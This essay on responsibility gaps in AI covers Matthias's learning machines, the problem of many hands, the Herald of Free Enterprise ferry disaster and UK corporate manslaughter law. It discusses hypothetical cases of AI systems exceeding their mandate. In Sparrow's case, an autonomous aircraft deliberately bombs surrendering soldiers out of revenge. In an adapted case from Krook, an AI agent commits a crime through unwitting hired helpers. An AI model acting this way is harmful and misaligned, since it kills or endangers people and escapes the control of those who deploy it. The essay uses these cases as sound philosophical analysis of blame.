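# Responsibility gaps in AI: unpredictable machines and many contributors

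## Two ways in which no one may be to blame

A responsibility gap occurs when a harm seems to call for blame but it would be unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn from experience, because he thought nobody has enough control over what such a machine will do. An older literature on governments and companies discusses similar harms that don't involve such machines. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one's part stands out. AI systems tend to raise both problems at once, because they can behave in ways their makers did not expect and because many people design, sell, regulate and use them.

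Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to worry about such gaps. People who can count on an excuse have less reason to take care, victims become less likely to receive compensation, and people whose anger has no proper target may turn it on a scapegoat. The paper also discusses a reply by Simpson and Müller, who are less worried. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse with no one at fault, and that a society can accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, while it is still in dispute whether anyone can set such standards for AI.

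Two invented harms help to pull the machine and the crowd apart.

Marta runs a plant nursery alone. She builds a cart that carries trays between the greenhouses and learns its routes from experience. She tests it for a year, keeps its speed low and watches it whenever customers are around, with a stop button in her pocket. One afternoon, the cart encounters low sun, wet gravel and the noise of a hose all at once. None of these had caused a problem before, but this time the cart swerves and breaks a customer's leg. No test she or any engineer could reasonably have run would have revealed the fault.

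In a village, fifty households draw water from one well. Each spring, every household spreads one bag of weedkiller on its garden, at the dose on the label. Nobody tracks the total. Thirty bags would be harmless, but fifty poison the water, and a child falls ill. If any one household had used no weedkiller, the other forty-nine bags would have made the child just as ill.

### What blame requires

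Philosophers list different conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three: a causal connection that includes some control over the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act. Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) gives four: agential capacity, a degree of causal responsibility, control, and knowledge. A person is culpable, meaning they can fairly be blamed for a wrong and have no valid excuse, only if they also did something wrong.

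Capacity is, roughly, the ability to understand a choice and to act on moral reasons. Most writers hold that today's autonomous systems lack it, which would rule out blaming the cart itself. Porter deliberately sets a low bar for the causal condition. A person need only be one salient factor in what happened, and the size of their causal contribution does not determine how much blame they bear. A toddler can be the main cause of a broken vase and bear no blame, while the parents, who never touched it, may bear some.

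The control condition requires that a person could have influenced what happened. Influence through a device counts, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for anything done with a lever or a voice command. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen. Ignorance doesn't excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. Philosophers disagree about how much awareness the condition requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes positions ranging from awareness that the act is wrong, all things considered, to only a capacity to notice what makes it wrong. What people should have known also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a programmer who released a worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new. He lost control of it because it multiplied much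 faster than he had expected. Few people would accept that excuse now.

Marta has the capacity, and she is a cause, since she built the cart and switched it on. But she lacks knowledge, so the control she did have, the button in her pocket, was of no use to her. She also did nothing wrong, unless running a learning machine near customers is itself wrong. Porter would question that, because she thinks people who hand a task to an autonomous system may be blameworthy even for a harm they could not foresee, if the purpose did not justify the risk they imposed. For this example, suppose that Marta's purpose did justify the risk.

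The households lack knowledge too, but giving it to them would not be enough. Marta would stop the cart if someone told her what it was about to do. A household that learned about the other forty-nine still could not keep the water clean by changing what it does in its own garden. At most it could warn the neighbours, because it has no control over the total. Van de Poel and Sand describe the same two difficulties. They find it eccentric to hold each person responsible for the whole of excessive climate change, which lies beyond any individual's control. They add that with new technologies such as AI, people may be unable to learn of a risk until it has come about.

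Porter retells a type of case, due to Harry Frankfurt, which suggests that a person who could not have changed the outcome does not always have an excuse. An agent decides to shoot someone. Unknown to her, a third party has planted a device in her brain that will force her to shoot if she wavers. She does not waver, so the device stays idle, and she shoots. She could not have done otherwise, yet most people hold her responsible, because the act came from her own deliberation. The same seems to apply to the well. If all fifty families knew what fifty bags would do and spread them anyway, none could excuse itself by saying that the other forty-nine bags would have been enough. The families in the story have an excuse because they neither controlled the total nor knew what it was.

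The phrase "many hands" calls for care because it covers several claims, and Porter separates three. The first is that outsiders cannot work out who did what. Here she agrees with Helen Nissenbaum, who warned against mistaking obscure responsibility for absent responsibility. The second is that each person's causal share is so weak that the outcome belongs only to the group. Porter rejects this because blame does not depend on the size of the share. The third, which she finds hardest to answer, is that the group met the conditions of control and knowledge but no single member did. This is close to van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart's definition of the problem of many hands, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They define it as a case where it is reasonable to hold the collective morally responsible but not reasonable to hold any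 individual responsible. Only this third claim produces a many-hands gap, a responsibility gap that arises because many people contributed and none of them did enough, or knew enough, to be open to blame for the result.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six cancer patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three, is a standard illustration of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. It also warns against concluding that nobody was responsible, since many of the people involved could have acted differently. Several people seem to have been at fault, with no single culprit. Braham and van Hees's term "fragmented responsibility" would fit, since it describes outcomes whose different features trace to different people.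 They reserve "responsibility void" for outcomes for which no individual is responsible.

### Other things that "responsible" can mean

Someone who asks who is responsible for the broken leg may want a culprit, an explanation, compensation, or a promise that it will not happen again. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accordingly divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, and they read Matthias as writing about one of them, the gap in culpability.

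Two of the other gaps concern accountability, the duty to explain oneself. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right and nobody is harmed, there is nothing to blame her for, but the patient still goes without an explanation. Public officials face the same problem, since they owe citizens an account of their decisions. The problem gets worse when an agency buys its software from a private firm that cannot or will not disclose how the software works.

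The fourth gap concerns forward-looking responsibility, a duty assigned in advance to make sure that something does or does not happen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who call this active responsibility, imagine a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that reducing their harmful side effects is not her job. Here the gap exists before any harm occurs. The gap can also arise when people recognise a duty but cannot carry it out, as when soldiers know they must use a new weapon lawfully but have had too little training to do so.

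Liability is the legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and it may exist without culpability. A legislature could make Marta pay for the injury to the customer's leg because she chose to run the cart and profits from it, even if everyone agrees that she did nothing wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", their term for treating such a change in the law as a full solution, because the change may leave moral practice as it was.

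A gap in one kind of responsibility need not be a gap in another. Marta is not culpable, but she may be liable, and she can account for every decision she took, though not for the swerve. From the next morning she also has a heavier duty than before, because she can no longer call a swerve unforeseeable. Liability is harder to assign in the village, because a court would struggle to pick a defendant when no single bag made the difference. Forward-looking responsibility is easier to arrange. The council can appoint someone to count the bags next spring, and that person can be blamed if they neglect the count.

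### Structural risk

People debating AI policy often use a different vocabulary and call some risks "structural". The term goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for readers in law and security policy. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where people use a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out structural risk, the danger that comes from how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances of many actors, rather than from a single accident or misuse.

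Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the First World War and to widen it. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody had to misuse them. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe imagine data analysis good enough to find an enemy's hidden missiles and submarines. Even a state with purely defensive aims would then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve AI. Circumstances can also shape the technology, since competition between firms or states can push people to accept hazards in the AI they build.

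Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that thinking in terms of misuse and accident directs attention to "the last step in a causal chain" and so to a short list of remedies, including punishing culpable individuals. In many situations, they say, the level of risk would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. For prevention, they therefore suggest that, as with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They do not say that no one is to blame, and their argument does not imply it. They also allow that malice may play a part in some of the outcomes they describe.

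Later usage has drifted towards blame. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper with Dafoe among its authors, describes structural risk in two ways. In the text, it covers harms that arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safeguards, would not have been enough to prevent the harm. A figure describes it as harm "where no single agent is at fault". Rohin Shah, the first author, had put the second idea more strongly in a comment on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, writing that to him the word suggested that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

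Either description can be true without the other. If fifty families knowingly poison their well, a change by any one family would prevent nothing, yet all fifty are at fault. If Marta had left her cart in the shed, the customer's leg would not have been injured, but she is not at fault. "No single agent is at fault" is also ambiguous, since it may mean that nobody is or that several are. Calling a risk structural therefore helps identify which remedies will work but leaves open whether anyone is to blame. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also acknowledges in a note that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries.

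### Two questions to ask of every case

Writers on AI often do not separate gaps caused by unpredictable machines from gaps caused by many contributors. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains Matthias's gap by the unpredictability of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, and then offers the problem of many hands as "another way of conceptualising this". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on teams of people and robot swarms, describes Matthias's gap as a harm for which no single link in a chain can rightly bear the blame, a description that would also fit the example of the village well. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) applies the term "responsibility gap" both to autonomous systems and to group votes.

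Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which Porter quotes, is stricter. A gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, no one is responsible for it, and a human person who had done the same thing would be responsible. The village has no gap on this definition, because its fifty agents are full human persons. The last clause is still useful because it suggests imagining a person in the machine's place and checking whether someone would then be to blame. The test below is similar but makes two substitutions instead of one. It was devised to sort the cases that follow and does not come from the literature.

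It applies only where a harm seems to call for blame and no one appears culpable.

- **The one-person question.** Would there still be no one to blame if one person had done everything the humans did? If so, the machine's unpredictability is enough to make the gap.
- **The predictable-machine question.** Would there still be no one to blame if the machine had been predictable? If so, dispersed contribution is enough.

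A machine counts as predictable here if a careful person who studied all of it could have foreseen what it would do. If no machine took part, the answer to whether the machine was predictable is yes, since the question makes no difference in that case.

| Still no one to blame if one person did everything? | Still no one to blame if the machine were predictable? | What makes the gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
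| Yes | No | Unpredictability alone: an autonomy gap | Marta's cart |
| No | Yes | Dispersed contribution alone: a many-hands gap | The village well |
| Yes | Yes | Either is enough without the other | A cart shared by fifty growers |
| No | No | Neither is enough; the gap needs both | Errands for an AI agent |

In the table, an autonomy gap is a responsibility gap that arises because a machine acted in a way no one could foresee or control.

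Suppose that fifty growers each train the shared cart for one afternoon, and that nobody has the job of overseeing the whole process. The cart swerves as Marta's did. If one grower had done all the training, she would have been in Marta's position. If someone who had watched all fifty afternoons could have predicted the swerve, each grower would still have seen only one afternoon. Better methods for predicting machines would therefore leave nobody to blame for the harm if no one person were in charge, and so would putting one person in charge without those methods.

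The errands example is adapted from a scenario of Krook's, in which a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime by hiring people online who do not know what they are part of. In this version, one of them photographs a door, another collects a key and a third drives a van. If one person had run every errand, she would have seen what they added up to and would be to blame for carrying on. The user would be to blame if the agent's conduct had been predictable.

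The one-person question has a limit as a test. Imagining that one person did what fifty people did also means imagining that this person knew everything the fifty knew. Porter quotes van de Poel's view that a collective "might know things that none of the individuals in the collective knows", but doubts that a company or an institution can know anything beyond what its members understand. The imagined person, however, would know it all, so the answer to the one-person question may be "no" either because each contribution was too small on its own or because the knowledge was scattered.

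TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a teaching unit for engineers, has a case that shows the difference. A promising new material becomes carcinogenic on contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies of cancer through the combined actions of four people. If one of the four knew about the reaction and another knew which powder the cleaners used, one person in all four roles would have had both facts, and there would be no gap. The remedy is to make the four talk to one another. A limit on each one's contribution, which would have saved the village well, would not help here. If nobody anywhere knew of the reaction, one person would have been as ignorant as the four, so the answer to both questions is yes. Since no machine is involved either, this looks like an ordinary accident and not a gap of either kind.

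The same difficulty arises with learning machines. A system's behaviour may surprise each of its makers even though someone with all their notes could have foreseen it. By the definitions used here, that is a many-hands gap, even if every engineer involved felt the behaviour was the machine's doing. If the answer to the one-person question is "no", it is therefore still necessary to ask who knew what, and whether anyone had the job of putting that knowledge together.

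## The Herald of Free Enterprise, 1987: many people at fault and no machine that decides

On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water ran onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a report by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, which the government set up after the disaster, puts the death toll at 193. The official inquiry's report, published in September 1987, counted 188 confirmed deaths. No machine made any decision in the disaster, since the doors had to be closed by someone at a control panel and nobody closed them that evening.

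### Who relied on whom

Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, found that each person who might have noticed the open doors had relied on somebody else. Closing them was the assistant bosun's job. He had opened them when the ferry arrived, worked until the bosun released him, then gone to his cabin, where he slept through the call to stations. The bosun was probably the last man on the vehicle deck, but he left the doors open because he had never regarded closing them as part of his duties.

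A 1984 instruction required the officer in charge of loading to make sure the doors were secure when the ship left port. Officers had come to read this as a duty to see that someone was at the controls. The loading officer that evening was the chief officer, who told the inquiry he had seen a man he took for the assistant bosun walking towards the controls. He then left for the bridge, where he also had to be for departure. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and no light there showed whether they were shut. Standing orders required captains to assume the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a problem. Nobody reported one, so the captain sailed.

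Managers ashore knew more about the danger than the crew did. The company's ships had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times before, and managers knew of some of these cases but had not warned the other captains. In 1985 the captain of a sister ship asked for indicator lights on the bridge, and one manager wondered in writing whether captains needed a light to tell them that the man on the doors was "awake and sober". Further requests in 1986 also failed. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted the lights to its other ships. It had also staffed the Zeebrugge run with one deck officer fewer than the Calais run, so the chief officer was needed in two places at sailing time.

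Sheen called the chief officer's failure the most immediate of the many faults. The court suspended the chief officer's certificate for two years and the captain's for one. But Sheen held that everyone in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility for its failure. He wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

### Thompson on excuses

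On the second full day of the inquiry, the company's counsel accepted "full responsibility" and blamed "avoidable human error both afloat and ashore" (Los Angeles Times, *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors*, 1987). Dennis Thompson's work on many hands gives reasons to be wary of such statements. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argues that the two usual ways of assigning responsibility for what a large organisation does both distort the idea of responsibility. These are hierarchical responsibility, which falls on the person at the top of the chain of command, and collective responsibility, which falls on everyone in the organisation together.

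Blaming the person at the top can be unfair to a leader who could not have prevented the outcome, and it can also let a leader off too lightly. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, describes a familiar ritual in which a leader "takes responsibility", suffers little for it, and so cuts short the search for anyone else at fault. Blaming the organisation alone allows no degrees of blame, because its members are then either all equally blameworthy or all excused. A steward who was serving drinks on the Herald would be judged the same as the manager who rejected the indicator lights.

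Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility, which rests on two criteria. A person meets the causal criterion if their act or omission was a cause of the outcome. They meet the volitional criterion if they could have done otherwise, which depends in particular on whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. These criteria are close to the control and knowledge conditions, though the volitional criterion also allows for degrees. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) works through the excuses that go with each criterion. The Herald's crew and the company's staff ashore could have offered all of them.

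The captain might say that any other captain in the fleet would have sailed on the same assumption. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He objects that anyone who accepts it from one person must accept it from each of the others, which leaves nobody responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present.

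Ignorance excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The managers did not know that this man would fall asleep on 6 March, but Thompson thinks ignorance is no excuse if an official should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. In 1983 an assistant bosun on a sister ship had also fallen asleep and left the doors open.

The chief officer's best excuse is compulsion, since he could not watch the doors and stand on the bridge at the same time. Thompson compares such officials to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. He argues that officials with few options are still responsible, but that whoever assigns blame must say which options were realistic. The chief officer could have stayed until the doors began to close and let the ship leave late.

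Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly, because it is much easier to name the people responsible for an unchecked door or a refusal to install lights than to name the person responsible for 193 deaths.

### The search for a guilty director

In June 1989, after an inquest jury had returned a verdict of unlawful killing, prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals, from the assistant bosun up to directors, with manslaughter. The company, which P&O had bought by then, was called P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd. It argued that under English law only a natural person can commit manslaughter, though it accepted that attributing a criminal state of mind to a corporation raises no conceptual difficulty. Mr Justice Turner rejected the argument in *P&O European Ferries (Dover) Ltd* (1991). Douglas notes in *Master or Servant* that the case established that a corporation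 could be convicted of manslaughter.

The trial collapsed in October 1990. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*, Turner told the jury there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the seven individuals, including the captain. The state then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, the two men whose lapses had led most directly to the disaster.

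Two rules of law led to this result. The first was that manslaughter by recklessness, as the courts then understood it, required an obvious and serious risk that a prudent person in the defendant's job would have recognised. The evidence of this was weak, partly because the bad practice was common and experienced captains had worked under the same system without thinking it dangerous. The second was the identification doctrine, under which a company's guilty mind had to be the mind of somebody senior enough to count as the company itself. If no such director was personally guilty of manslaughter, neither was the company. The prosecution could not add together several people's failings to make the company guilty.

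Later cases confirmed how much the doctrine protected large organisations. After a train crash at Southall in London, the train operator faced seven counts of manslaughter, and in 1999 the trial judge ruled that the prosecution had to identify a guilty individual. According to the judgment on BAILII, a free database of court decisions, the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether a company could be convicted without one, and the court said no. LCCSA's *Attorney-General's Reference (No.2 of 1999)* (2000), a solicitors' association's note on the decision, adds that the prosecution did not need evidence of the defendant's state of mind.

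Cirell and Bennett (2005), in *Back in the line of fire*, describe the same obstacle in the prosecution of Barrow council over an outbreak of legionnaires' disease at its arts centre. The judge directed the jury to acquit the council because the law required a "controlling mind". The jury could not agree on the manslaughter charges against the council's design services manager, but convicted her of health and safety offences. A small firm whose owner gives the orders has an obvious controlling mind, but a large organisation may have none because its orders pass through so many offices. This made the organisations with the most people the hardest to convict.

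Parliament replaced this rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Under section 1, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect. Senior management's part in organising the activities must also be a substantial element of the breach, but the prosecution no longer has to prove that any one manager committed manslaughter. Juries may also consider attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation that encouraged the failure, which is close to what Sheen meant by sloppiness.

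The Herald's owners would probably have had a case to answer under this test. Managers had chosen the standing orders, kept staffing thin and refused requests for the lights, and these were all ways of organising the ferry's work. Still, the Act has not made convictions easy. Gilbart's *Sentencing Remarks* records a guilty plea by Lion Steel, whose employee Steven Berry fell some 13 metres through a factory skylight in 2008. But in *R v Cornish and Maidstone Tunbridge Wells Ruling 2016* (2016), the judge began from the older cases on gross negligence and stopped the trial of an NHS trust.

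Other prosecutions fail because prosecutors cannot prove what caused the deaths. The Act no longer requires them to find one guilty director, but they must still prove the cause. Pinsent Masons' *Acquittals highlight high bar to UK corporate manslaughter prosecution* describes the case against Wood Treatment Limited, after an explosion at a mill killed four workers. In 2021 Lord Justice Edis and his colleagues upheld a ruling that there was no case to answer, because the explosion might have had an innocent cause.

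Lawyers also disagree over how much the senior-management clause requires. Local Government Lawyer's *Corporate manslaughter and public bodies* warns large organisations of a "somewhat circular argument" that any activity that could kill someone must have been important enough for senior managers to have organised it. If courts accept this argument, the clause will do little to protect the organisations that delegate most.

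### Several people to blame, or none

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, use the ferry to distinguish the problem of many hands from a responsibility gap. They compare the ferry case to stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, but the walker has no way of finding out who that was. They call this an epistemic problem, one about what we can know, whereas a responsibility gap is an ontological problem, in which nobody is responsible. In their view, the assistant bosun, the person who failed to check and the designers who fitted no lights were all morally responsible, and the difficulty is knowing who is responsible for what and to what extent.

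Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at TU Delft, and his colleagues have defined the problem of many hands in two ways. In a 2012 article they proposed treating it as a morally problematic gap in the distribution of responsibility. The 2015 book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart uses the narrower definition already quoted, under which only the collective is responsible. If several people are to blame for the ferry disaster, it cannot be a many-hands problem in this narrower sense, at least as far as blame goes.

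Part of the disagreement is only about words. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes a third, looser formulation by van de Poel and Zwart, "the problem of attributing or allocating individual responsibility in collective settings", which easily covers Lauwaert and Oimann's ferry case. The remaining dispute is whether the involvement of many people can leave nobody to blame at all, or only makes it hard to work out who is to blame.

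The inquiry supports Lauwaert and Oimann on the question of blame, since it found several people at fault, including the chief officer, whose duty was to prevent exactly what happened. It supports their claim that the difficulty is one of knowledge only with a good deal of qualification. Within months Sheen had established who slept, who assumed the doors were shut and who turned down requests for indicator lights, and he traced the missing lights to managers as well as to the design. He could not settle how much of the disaster each person should answer for, and it is hard to see what further evidence would settle it. Thompson doubts that the shares add up to the whole, writing that even after investigators have blamed everyone as far as is fair, the harm still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did.

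A defender of the 2015 definition could argue that the assistant bosun is to blame for going to sleep, but that it seems excessive to blame him for 193 deaths. The defender could then conclude that, if the same is true of everyone else, only the company is left to answer for the deaths. This argument works fairly well for the assistant bosun, but it is much less convincing for the chief officer, or for managers who knew that ships had sailed with open doors and had the means to stop it.

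The 2012 definition fits the ferry better, because it also covers duties that nobody held before the accident. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that the 2015 book distinguishes five senses of responsibility (accountability, blameworthiness, liability, obligation and virtue) and describes a problem of many hands for each. The Herald had a gap in obligation every time it sailed, because nobody had to tell the captain that the doors were shut. One person did have a duty to close the doors and another to see that they were secure, although the second duty had weakened in practice.

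Strictly, the two questions do not apply to the ferry, because several people were culpable and so there was no responsibility gap. But the criminal trial produced something that looked like one, and the questions help explain why. If one person had refused the lights, written the standing orders, slept through the call to stations and then taken the ship to sea, that person would plainly have been to blame, and a jury might well have convicted. The answer to the one-person question is therefore no. The answer to the predictable-machine question is yes, because the doors were already predictable. The answers are the same for the village well, except that the households had an excuse and most of the people who contributed to the Herald disaster did not.

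Answering the one-person question requires treating everyone's combined conduct as a single defendant's, which the prosecution could not do in 1990. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 permits something similar for organisations, because the jury judges how the whole activity was managed.

### Duties assigned before the next accident

Thompson's main remedy is "prospective design responsibility". Investigators first separate the structural defects from the individual errors. The organisation then names particular people as overseers, who must monitor its structure and change it or recommend changes. If the structure fails again, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many hands caused the accident. Thompson admits that, ironically, this solution to the problem of many hands creates more hands, but their duties are more exact.

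He turns to the future because blaming the people who designed a faulty organisation tends to raise the problem of many hands again. Those who knew about a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, and those who had the power may not have known, though they usually should have. The ferry captains knew that they could not see the doors, and the managers held the budget for lights. The managers could not plead ignorance, because the captains had told them. But nobody ashore had the specific job of acting on such warnings, so each manager could treat the captains' request as a passing suggestion.

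The International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory for passenger ships in 1998, includes a duty of the kind Thompson recommends. Every shipping company must name a person ashore who monitors safety and has direct access to the highest level of management. Crew can now send a request for door lights to that person, and a director who ignores it will find it harder to claim not to have known about it.

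Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead compulsion or ignorance. These aims tend to conflict, because the best information about an organisation usually comes from friends and colleagues inside it. His example is oil-drilling regulators who hope for jobs in the industry. They may know the rigs well, but their judgement is not independent.

He also thinks that investigators should say who did what, even when nobody will be punished. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to assign individual blame, and for sentences such as "information was not shared", which leave readers unable to tell whose job needs redesigning. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch, by contrast, investigates to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. The two approaches need not conflict, because investigators can report, without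 calling anyone guilty, that the bosun thought the doors were not his job and that the managers refused the lights. These facts are necessary for a redesign.

Corporate liability deals with cases where the blame individuals bear falls short of the harm. Philip Pettit, whom *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* quotes, argues that "the door will open to abuses" if group agents, organisations that can decide and be blamed in their own right, escape responsibility. People could then arrange their affairs so that nobody answers for the result. Thompson favours fining organisations whether or not they are moral agents. He objects only to holding the organisation alone responsible, because its members bear the consequences anyway, and because penalties that ignore who did what give no one in particular a reason to take care.

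The 2007 Act is open to part of that objection. It creates no offence for individuals, and section 18 rules out convicting a manager for helping the organisation commit corporate manslaughter. A manager can still be charged separately with gross negligence manslaughter, but that again depends on proof against one person. The main penalty is a fine, which a council or hospital trust pays out of public money. A court may also order the organisation to correct the breach and its causes within a set time. Such an order could have required a shipping company to install the lights.

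## The learning elevator and the autonomous weapon: careful people and an unpredictable machine

People left the Herald's doors open, but a machine that changes its own behaviour through experience can cause harm even if everyone who built and used it took care. Matthias discussed such machines in *The responsibility gap*, which he published in 2004 while working at the University of Kassel's computing centre. His examples include an office elevator, a Mars rover and Sony's robot dog.

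### How an operating manual hands over control

Matthias starts from the control condition, which holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely between courses of action. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who that person is. It describes how the machine will respond to each thing the operator does, which gives her control, and she accepts responsibility for the results by switching the machine on. If the machine then does something the manual doesn't describe, her control was incomplete, and responsibility returns to the manufacturer. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for candles. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible for the fire, but if a candle explodes, we blame the maker, because candles are not supposed to explode.

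Matthias describes a NASA technician who steers a rover on Mars by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. A sandstorm hides a hole, and the rover falls in. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss, and that society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

Unlike the rover, the elevator learns by trial and error where people in a tall office building tend to wait. If the 34th floor hosts a week-long conference, the software should start leaving idle cars there and stop when the conference ends. One day the elevator strands an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that nobody there could have predicted or prevented this wait, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Even if there is a mathematical proof that the software will eventually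 reach the shortest possible total waiting time, the proof allows for mistakes along the way.

Matthias's argument depends on those mistakes. A system that learns by trial and error has to try things that may turn out badly, and a designer who prevented every error would also prevent the learning. So an error doesn't show that somebody did a job badly, though people normally infer that when a machine fails. Matthias doesn't think human supervision can fill the gap. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in tissue samples from places without an experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each result, nobody would need the program.

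Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap. He thinks most people would refuse to give them up, because simpler programs cannot handle work such as traffic control or planetary exploration. He says moral practice and legislation must therefore find a way to address the gap, but he does not propose one.

The Mars rover case exposes a weak point in this argument. The technician lacked control there too, and Matthias accepted that nobody was responsible and that society should bear the cost. He does not explain why the elevator case should be treated differently. Part of the answer may be that he expects such cases to become more common. The rest must be that some of these harms seem to call for blame. The elevator is a poor example of this, because few people would want someone blamed for a missed meeting. The robot dog is a better one. In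 Matthias's story, it discovers that galloping saves battery power, runs around the apartment and injures a small child.

### Which premises hold for language models

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and developers mostly fix them at release, so the people who test the model before release are testing the same weights that the public will use. Matthias's premise that useful machines must keep learning while people use them therefore mostly fails for language models.

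Matthias distinguished a finished network from a system that is still learning in use. Engineers can probe a finished network with test patterns to infer what it has learned, but they cannot fully check a system that is still learning, even indirectly, because it keeps changing. By his classification, a language model is closer to the finished network. Developers use trial-and-error learning on language models, but mostly before release, when mistakes can do less harm.

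His other premises hold up better. He wrote that nobody can look at a neural network's weights and read what it has learned, and that is still largely true, although researchers can now interpret some of what happens inside. He also thought a machine's surroundings would increasingly shape its behaviour. Surroundings affect a language model mainly through the text it receives, such as a user's request, a web page or notes saved from an earlier task. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible texts.

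The premise that people cannot supervise the machine is true of some uses and not others. Someone who reads a letter that a model drafted before sending it is supervising, but nobody can follow an AI agent step by step if it takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes. The weakest premise is that society cannot do without such systems. A company that uses a model to answer complaints could go back to employing people, even if it would rather not.

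The learning elevator's manual goes out of date as the machine learns, whereas a language model never had a manual in Matthias's sense, because its developer cannot list in advance what it will do with every request. The user therefore never gains the kind of control that the operator of an ordinary machine has. In another respect, developers have more control than Matthias expected. He thought of programs that act out of their creators' sight, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can look for errors, correct them and withdraw the model. If the company learns of a dangerous error and keeps the model running, it has made a new decision and can no longer say the error surprised it.

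### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons but draws the opposite practical conclusion, that armies should not use them. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that this was not a targeting error and that the machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that it wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. Prosecutors would immediately charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime.

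Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that kills without anyone answering for it treats its enemies "like vermin", and the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

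Sparrow then considers who might be to blame for the bombing. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it out. More importantly, an autonomous system can by definition make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

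The commander looks like a better candidate for responsibility. Officers who order long-range artillery fire know that shells may miss, and they remain responsible for the people the shells kill. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but he thinks autonomous weapons are different. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choices.

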